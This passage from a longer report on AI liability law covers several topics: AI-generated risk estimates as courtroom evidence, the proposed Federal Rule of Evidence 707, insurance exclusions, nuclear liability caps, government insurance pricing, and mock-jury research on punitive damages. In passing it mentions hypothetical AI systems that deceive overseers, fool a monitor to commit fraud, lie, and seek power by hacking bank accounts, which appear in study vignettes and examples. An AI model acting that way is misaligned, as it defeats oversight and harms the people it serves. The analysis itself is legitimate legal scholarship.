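The models' agreement could impress jurors, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right. The models were trained on much of the same text, probably including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the estimates are unlikely to be independent judgments. More expensive models also gave higher estimates, rising for a typical model from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, so a lawyer could choose a model whose estimate suits their case.

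Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine-generated evidence like this when no expert presents it. The party offering the evidence would have to meet the same reliability standard as for expert testimony, as Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence*. The models' 10% estimate would probably fail that standard, for much the same reasons as the human surveys. The rule could also apply to evidence of misbehavior rates, because an AI model often decides which runs count as cheating.

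Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. In May 2025 the federal committee on evidence rules voted 8 to 1 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The comment period ended in February 2026. The committee reviewed the proposal on May 7 (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*) and decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that more than three years would pass before any version could take effect.

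LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the committee planned a small conference on the draft that autumn. The American Bar Association opposes the rule, arguing that existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Some critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth has also suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions". That wording would help in AI cases by more clearly separating a model's conclusion about risk from an ordinary log of what an agent did.

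### What insurers cover

Many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk, so their prices may offer courts little evidence of its size. Those prices might otherwise be better evidence than a survey, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

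An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Losses like these can occur when copies of the same AI system fail together.

Some insurers sell specialized cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for certain claims if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. The insurer has to measure the tool's error rate to offer such a policy, and its assessment could later be useful evidence of how the tool performed at the start, but not of the chance of a catastrophe. The Financial Times also reported in 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Either amount is a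 small fraction of the roughly $10 billion that Weil thinks insurance could cover.

A premium reflects the insurer's loss only up to the policy limit, and it also includes expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. An insurer may exclude a risk because it thinks the risk is large, or only because it can't tell how large it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 411 also bars parties from using the fact that someone had or lacked liability insurance to prove that the person was careless.

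### How nuclear law handles larger losses

The United States met a similar problem with nuclear power, because no insurer would cover the worst accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy insurance and limits what they owe for an accident. As of 2024, each reactor site needed $500 million of private insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, all the country's reactor operators would contribute, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress would decide what else to do for the victims.

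Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the limit on liability helps victims collect quickly but does not reduce the harm an accident could do. They also note that operators remain liable for damage other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Applied to AI, this rule would cover a developer whose poor security let someone steal a dangerous model. They suggest that a limit on liability could persuade AI developers to accept demanding safety standards in return.

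The Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, is a poor model for estimating the harm risked because it doesn't require anyone to estimate it. Courts compensate victims after an accident, and operators pay nothing for a meltdown that could have happened but didn't. If an AI system caused a $1 trillion catastrophe, a $16 billion limit would leave more than 98% of the loss with victims and taxpayers.

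The government also once charged nuclear operators fees for promising to cover losses above their private insurance. Trout notes that it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. Running a plant more safely therefore did not lower its fee.

### Whether a government price could guide a court

Trout wants the government to insure developers against AI catastrophes at a price that reflects the risk. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to buy this insurance before each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts would estimate their probabilities in a regular survey, perhaps yearly. For example, they might estimate the chance that a model trained with a given amount of computing power would cause a particular disaster within ten years.

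The survey would include the developers, who know the most about their systems but would want low fees. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted earn higher scores. Suppose 30% of experts say that a risk exceeds 1%, but the group had predicted that only 15% would. Under the method's standard scoring, that answer earns ln(30 ÷ 15), or 0.69. The opposite answer earns ln(70 ÷ 85), or −0.19, because 70% gave it and the group had predicted 85%.

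In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do so. But a developer could gain more from a lower fee than from the reward. Trout would therefore raise the rewards, make sure most respondents were independent, or ignore a developer's answers when setting its fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. The method also rewards an answer for being surprisingly common, whether or not it is true, so it can't correct an error that most experts share, such as their underestimate of AI progress.

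These prices would be useful in court because the government would publish them before anyone was hurt, and many people with no stake in the lawsuit would have contributed to them. If the survey implied a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster for models of a certain size, a jury could take $100 million as its starting point for the expected harm. A developer that had taken part in the survey would also find it hard to say that it had never considered the risk.

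But the fee would depend on computing power, so two developers that used the same amount would pay the same, even if one had trained an honest system and the other a system that deceived its overseers. The jury would still need evidence from tests and logs to adjust the figure. A developer that had already paid $100 million for the risk could also fairly object to paying another $100 million for it in punitive damages. At most, the court should charge it for any risk the fee didn't cover.

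Trout acknowledges that government insurance could never pay a claim for human extinction. For that risk, the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous training, and its size would depend entirely on the experts' estimates.

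## How jurors judge risk and set damages

Even if a judge admits a good estimate of a risk, jurors have to turn it into a damages award. Weil told Filan that juries don't have to do this accurately, as long as their awards roughly track the risk and aren't consistently too high or too low. Psychologists and economists have tested whether awards meet both conditions, mostly with mock jurors who read or watched a short case and then gave a verdict.

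### Agreement about outrage but not about dollars

For *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury and won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was on a scale from 0 to 6. A second group used the same scale to rate how severely the company should be punished, and a third chose an amount of punitive damages.

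The researchers then drew random groups of 12 answers and treated the median of each group as a jury's verdict. They measured how well one set of simulated juries agreed with another, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollar awards. Men and women, rich and poor, and white, Black and Hispanic participants all ranked the cases in almost the same order by the punishment deserved, though women were slightly more severe.

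Jurors' dollar awards probably vary more than their ratings because the rating scale has an upper limit and dollar amounts don't. Psychologists get similarly scattered answers when they ask people to assign numbers to the loudness of sounds without giving them a reference sound. In one case against a large company, the median simulated verdict was $2 million, but 95% of the verdicts ranged from $500,000 to $15 million.

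In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book that collects most of these experiments, Feigenson (2003) accepts that awards vary a lot but questions the standard they are held to. An agreement of 0.42 is about as strong as the link between law school admission scores and first-year grades, and nobody has said how predictable such awards could be.

Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues also found that real punitive awards were fairly predictable from the facts of the case. They analyzed the logarithms of the awards, and on a logarithmic scale the gap between $1 million and $10 million is the same size as the gap between $100,000 and $1 million. Sunstein and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because defendants pay the dollar amount, which can still vary widely when its logarithm is fairly predictable.

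Exxon helped pay for much of this research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The researchers say Exxon is not responsible for their conclusions. Feigenson finds their data sound but thinks the researchers sometimes describe juries more harshly than the data justify.

### What deliberation does

Real jurors talk to each other before they decide, which might smooth out their differences. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* with 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury watched a video of one of 15 injury cases. The jurors wrote down their own verdicts and then had 30 minutes to agree on a shared verdict.

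In serious cases, deliberation raised the awards sharply. In the case of a seaman injured by molten sulfur, the median individual chose $1.5 million and the median jury chose $10 million. A tenth of the juries awarded $50 million or more. In the mildest cases, juries recommended slightly less punishment than their members had. In this pattern, called group polarization, discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned.

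Juries that chose the same punishment rating still awarded very different amounts of money. Among juries that chose 4 on a scale from 0 to 8, the lowest tenth of awards were $200,000 or less and the highest tenth were $5 million or more. Across all cases, agreement between sets of juries was 0.69 for the rating and 0.24 for the dollar award.

Schkade and colleagues square the 0.24 correlation and conclude that only 6% of the variation in awards came from differences between the cases. That figure is probably too low. If each award is the right figure for the case plus random noise, the correlation itself gives the share due to the cases, so 24% of the variation would come from the cases and 76% from noise.

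Feigenson's kinder explanation for the higher awards is that jurors may have heard good arguments they hadn't thought of. The researchers did not analyze what the jurors said to each other, so the experiment can't show whether this happened.

### Whether jurors follow a deterrence formula

Weil proposes setting punitive damages by formula, as do Polinsky and Shavell, whose formula raises damages when a company is likely to escape being sued. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, gave 699 people in Phoenix three injury cases, each with $200,000 in compensatory damages. They told participants that the company would have to pay in only 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 such cases. The last two columns compare the awards with those Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would require.

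| Chance that the company pays | Typical punitive award | Award under the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $894,000 | $19.8 million |
| 1 in 10 | $973,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 5 | $1,012,000 | $800,000 |

The multiplier falls by a factor of almost 25 from the first row to the last, while the awards barely change. The small rise in awards was in the wrong direction and was not statistically significant. Participants didn't use the probability, even though the instructions mentioned deterrence and the probability was the only number that varied between versions of a case.

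Jurors might not have known how to calculate damages for deterrence. In a later experiment that Feigenson describes, Viscusi gave mock jurors instructions that Polinsky and Shavell had written, including a table of multipliers. To find the deterrence figure, jurors only had to look up a multiplier and apply it to the compensatory damages. About 15% got it right, while 78% gave a wrong figure and about 7% gave none. When the correct multiplier was 99, the jurors' figures implied a multiplier below 2. Viscusi (2002) concluded that jurors were unwilling or unable to follow the instructions.

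Feigenson blames the long, complicated instructions and thinks simpler ones might have worked. But Weil's formula is harder to follow than those instructions, because jurors would have to estimate four quantities before doing any arithmetic.

Some people also reject the principle. Schkade and colleagues told 84 University of Chicago law students about a judge who canceled a punitive award because the company was certain to pay for all the harm it did. Most of the students disagreed with the judge, although their school teaches deterrence theory in the first year.

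### Small probabilities and large losses

Viscusi's airline experiment comes closest to the risks in Weil's proposal. As Feigenson recounts, an airline decided not to spend $2,000 repairing a cargo door, and an accident followed. Each participant read one of four versions:

| Chance of an accident | Loss if it happened | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $15,000 in property | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 million in property | $1,500 |
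| 1 in 100,000 | $150 million, with 29 deaths | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.5 billion, with 290 deaths | $1,500 |

The repair cost more than the expected loss in every version, so the airline was not even negligent on a strict cost-benefit test. Yet 74% to 78% of participants voted for punitive damages in the two property cases, and 95% to 96% did so in the two cases with deaths, although the larger loss in those cases was much less likely.

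Feigenson doesn't think this proves that jurors made a mistake. Jurors may believe that a company should spend somewhat more than the expected loss when lives are at stake, and here the difference was only $500. Also, both low-probability accidents killed people and neither of the others did, so the experiment can't separate neglect of small probabilities from a strong dislike of deaths.

Some results suggest that people have trouble with small probabilities. They tend to overestimate rare causes of death, such as botulism, and underestimate common ones, such as stroke. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports Viscusi's experiments with almost 500 potential jurors, who made the greatest errors in applying negligence rules when the probability was low and the loss was large.

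In another of Viscusi's experiments, participants set damages for what might have happened. In Feigenson's example, a company caused $10 million in losses but had a 90% chance of causing losses as high as $100 million. Many people based the award on the worst case. That error is modest when the worst case is very likely, as in this example, where the expected loss could be as much as $91 million. In Weil's clinical trial example, an award based on the $1 trillion worst case would be 500 times the correct $2 billion.

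None of these experiments asked jurors to set damages for a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that had not happened. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that jurors would treat a risk of one in a million very differently from a risk of one in 100,000, even though the correct award would be ten times larger for the second. Expressing the risk as a frequency might help people understand it, but participants in the detection experiment saw frequencies such as "1 out of 100" and still ignored them.

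### Hindsight

Once people know that something happened, they tend to think it was more likely than they would have thought beforehand. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should take precautions against a possible flood, and another whether it should have taken them after a flood had happened. Three-quarters of the first group thought the risk too small to justify the precautions, while a majority of the second found the city negligent for not taking them. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

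Hastie, Schkade and Payne found a similar gap in a case about a railroad that wanted to carry toxic herbicides along a dangerous mountain track. A third of the participants who judged the case before any accident would have kept the trains off the track. Two-thirds of a second group, who were told that an accident had happened, voted for punitive damages.

In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Richard Lempert criticized the railroad experiment because its two groups also received different information about things other than the accident, which may explain part of the gap. Feigenson agrees but considers hindsight bias well established by other studies.

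In the drug trial, hindsight would make the fraud seem more predictable than it was. Its effect on the estimated risk of catastrophe is less clear. Jurors who have just heard how the system fooled its monitor may think that it could easily have done something worse, or they may reason that the danger can't have been great because no catastrophe happened. Nobody has studied this by giving two groups the same test results for an AI system, telling only one group about a small failure, and asking both to estimate the chance of a large one.

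### When a company weighs risk against cost

Courts want developers to study the dangers of their systems, but jurors may punish them for doing so. Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* reports an experiment in which a car company knew that a faulty electrical design caused ten burn deaths a year and decided not to change it. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of a new design with the value of the lives it would save.

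Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Feigenson reports that the median award was ten times higher when the company had done one. Another kind of average was only one and a half times higher, and that difference was not quite statistically significant. Companies that put a higher value on a life also paid more, perhaps because the larger figure gave jurors a higher starting point.

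In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun was not surprised, given the public anger at Ford for rejecting an $11 safety change to its Pinto after a cost-benefit analysis. MacCoun also cautioned that simulated trials can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials.

An AI developer's safety team might write that a system has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe and that delaying its release would cost $500 million. Weil's proposal depends on developers making this kind of estimate and acting on it. If jurors react as Viscusi's participants did, the developer's lawyers will advise the team not to put the estimate in writing.

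### Anchors

An anchor is a number that pulls people's estimates toward it, even if it is irrelevant. In a study that Feigenson describes, mock jurors set punitive damages against a company that had already paid $24.5 million in compensation for an environmental accident. The median award was $15 million when the plaintiffs' lawyer asked for between $15 million and $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer asked for between $50 million and $150 million.

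This result is among the least disputed, because psychologists have found anchoring in many kinds of estimates since the 1970s. Feigenson adds that jurors most often said they had started from the compensatory award, which the law allows them to consider. Legal limits on damages can also act as anchors, and some have raised average awards.

Anchoring would be a serious problem under Weil's proposal because the numbers are so large. A plaintiff's expert must mention the $1 trillion loss to explain the $2 billion figure, and jurors who have heard the larger number may then consider $10 billion lenient.

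### How people divide blame between an AI system and its makers

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with adults in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after dealing with a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party.

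In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asked the system only to make money. The system chose on its own to hack, much as the recruiting system chose to lie. Participants rated the system's role in causing the losses at 80 and the user's at 42. They also blamed the system more (78 versus 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the harm (68 versus 38).

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the system decided for itself:

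| What happened | Cause: AI / user | Blame: AI / user | Foresight: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI sought power and chose to hack for money | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

Participants' ratings of cause and blame are almost the same in the last two rows, even though the two systems pose very different risks. A system that seeks power has a reason to go on to something bigger. Participants might have noticed this difference if asked how dangerous each system was, but a jury that sets punitive damages by its sense of blame could easily miss it.

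The third study swapped the roles of the human and the AI. People who chose to hack after an AI told them to make money scored 93 for cause and 94 for blame, compared with 80 and 74 for an AI in the same position. Participants held the AI responsible, but less so than a person who did the same thing.

The fourth study added a developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors, and a user then ordered the hacking. In the other, the developer skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and left the system unsupervised. Participants rated the developer as highly responsible in both versions, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

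This might reassure people who worry that developers will avoid testing, since a developer that never tested fared no better than one that ignored its test results. But the user was a criminal in one version and careless in the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing. The result also conflicts somewhat with Viscusi's finding that jurors punish companies for analyzing a risk.

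When the story included the developer, participants gave users lower ratings than in the second study, especially when the users had not ordered the hacking. The AI's ratings hardly changed. In a real lawsuit, a jury cannot make an AI system pay, so any blame it places on the system must fall on somebody else or on nobody. Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants to reassign that blame.

The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool scored 78 for cause and the language model 69. The user scored 25, down from 51 in the second study. If real jurors react the same way, a company that deployed an agent could reduce its share of the blame by having its expert describe every component. However, the two studies recruited separate groups, with average ages of 45 and 38, so some of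 the drop may reflect who took part.

These studies used only one crime, and participants neither deliberated nor set damages. Their ratings add up to well over 100, so they aren't shares of a total. The earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review has mixed results. In some studies, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers. In a medical study they blamed people and AI about equally, and in a farming study they blamed a robot less than a human or a company.

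### Verdicts and settlements so far

Real juries have decided few comparable cases. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using its Autopilot driving software killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025, the jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million and found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

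In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a trial over the harm that social media had done to a young user. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta ($4.2 million) and 30% on YouTube ($1.8 million). The jury had to find only that each company was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not its sole cause.

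Tesla's damages were about 40 times the total in Los Angeles, but a death and a mental injury are very different losses, so the difference doesn't show that juries are erratic. Punitive damages were equal to compensatory damages in Los Angeles and about 4.7 times Tesla's share of them in Miami. Both ratios are far below the 200 to 1 in Weil's example, and neither jury had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

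The families who settled with Character.AI did not make the amounts public, so those cases provide little evidence of what a jury would award for a death involving a chatbot. *Raine v. OpenAI* was still in litigation when Carro and Lagnado wrote their paper. Settlements like Character.AI's also leave later juries and judges with fewer cases to use for comparison.

Real juries award punitive damages much less often than mock ones. Hastie, Schkade and Payne gave mock juries four cases in which courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages, and 58% of the juries awarded them anyway. The trial judges in two of those cases had also thought punitive damages were appropriate. A study of 74 American counties between 1988 and 1990, which Feigenson cites, found punitive damages in 4.5% of civil cases that reached a verdict. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Hastie, Schkade and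 Payne chose cases where punitive damages were in dispute, and in most lawsuits they aren't.

### Whether the errors cancel out

Juries might, on average, meet Weil's requirement that they not lean consistently one way, but only by luck. In the experiments, mock jurors were too harsh on the airline and on companies that narrowly avoided a worse accident, and far too lenient when the multiplier should have been 99. These errors arise in different kinds of cases, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out for AI developers.

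The requirement that awards track the risk is harder to meet. Suppose one developer's system has an expected harm of $10 million and another's has $1 billion, and juries award $505 million against each. The average award equals the average expected harm, but the safer developer pays about 50 times what it should, the more dangerous one pays about half, and neither would save anything by reducing its risk. The detection experiment found a similar pattern.

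Judges' corrections can also make awards too low on average, even when juries' errors balance out. Judges often cut awards that are too high, but as Sunstein and colleagues note, federal judges are not allowed to raise awards that are too low. If the right award is $10 million and juries are equally likely to award $1 million, $4 million or $25 million, the average award is correct. If judges cut every $25 million award to $10 million, the average falls to $5 million.

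Feigenson's best defense of juries is that jurors who ignore deterrence formulas may be pursuing another legitimate purpose of punitive damages, punishing conduct that deserves it. This is a fair point about existing law, but it gives Weil's proposal little support, because his damages are meant to charge for risk rather than to punish. If a legislature adopted that purpose, a jury that based the amount on its outrage would be misapplying the law.

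### Ways to make awards more reliable

Courts could divide the trial into phases, so that jurors decide who was liable and how much the patients lost before hearing anything about catastrophes. This would keep talk of extinction from affecting the ordinary claim. It would do less to reduce hindsight bias, because the jurors would still know about the fraud in the second phase. A better protection against that bias would be to have experts estimate the risk from the developer's files as they stood at release, without telling them what happened later.

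The judge could also use a special verdict form, on which jurors answer separate questions instead of giving a single total. They might state the probability of a catastrophe and its cost, and the judge would multiply the two. This is an easy improvement, since about 85% of mock jurors failed to apply a simple multiplier correctly. The form can't correct a bad probability estimate, but it does let an appeals court see which figure was unreasonable.

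Sunstein and colleagues suggest that jurors rate how severely to punish the company, and that the court convert the rating into dollars using a formula based on the views of the whole population. In their data, simulated juries that gave only a rating predicted the public's typical dollar award better than those that named a sum. This method would make awards more consistent, but the ratings would measure outrage rather than risk. A scale for Weil's purposes would need to list probabilities, perhaps from one in 100 to one in a million, with each step a tenth as likely as the one before. Nobody seems to have tested such a scale with jurors.

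Comparison cases could help for a different reason. Sunstein and colleagues found that people who see one case by itself tend to place it near the middle of the scale, because they have nothing to compare it with. Jurors could instead rank the defendant's conduct among several earlier cases with known awards. Hardly any such cases exist for AI yet, so the first few verdicts, even if wrong, would strongly influence later ones. Worked examples written by a legislature or an expert body would be a safer starting point.

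Another option is to let judges set the amount, as Connecticut, Kansas and Ohio already did for punitive damages by 1997. Judges did better than jurors in the airline experiment. About 30% of judges voted for punitive damages overall, though 69% did when 290 people died. In *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, Viscusi tested almost 100 judges and found that they avoided many of jurors' errors but still made systematic ones about small probabilities of large losses, the kind of risk Weil would need them to assess. Lempert sees little reason to think that judges are less biased than jurors.

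The researchers' most ambitious proposal would replace both judge and jury with a schedule of awards drawn up by specialists. For catastrophic risk, this would prevent the emotions of a particular trial from affecting the estimate, and similar developers would pay similar amounts. It would not resolve the enormous differences between specialists' own estimates of AI risk.

A mixed system would probably work better than any of these alone. Jurors are well suited to deciding what the AI system did, whether the developer behaved reasonably and how badly the developer behaved, since different groups of people largely agree in their moral judgments. A neutral panel could estimate a range for the probability of a catastrophe, and the judge could do the arithmetic. The jury could still choose a figure within that range if it found one side's evidence more convincing, so it would have a real say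 without having to invent a probability.
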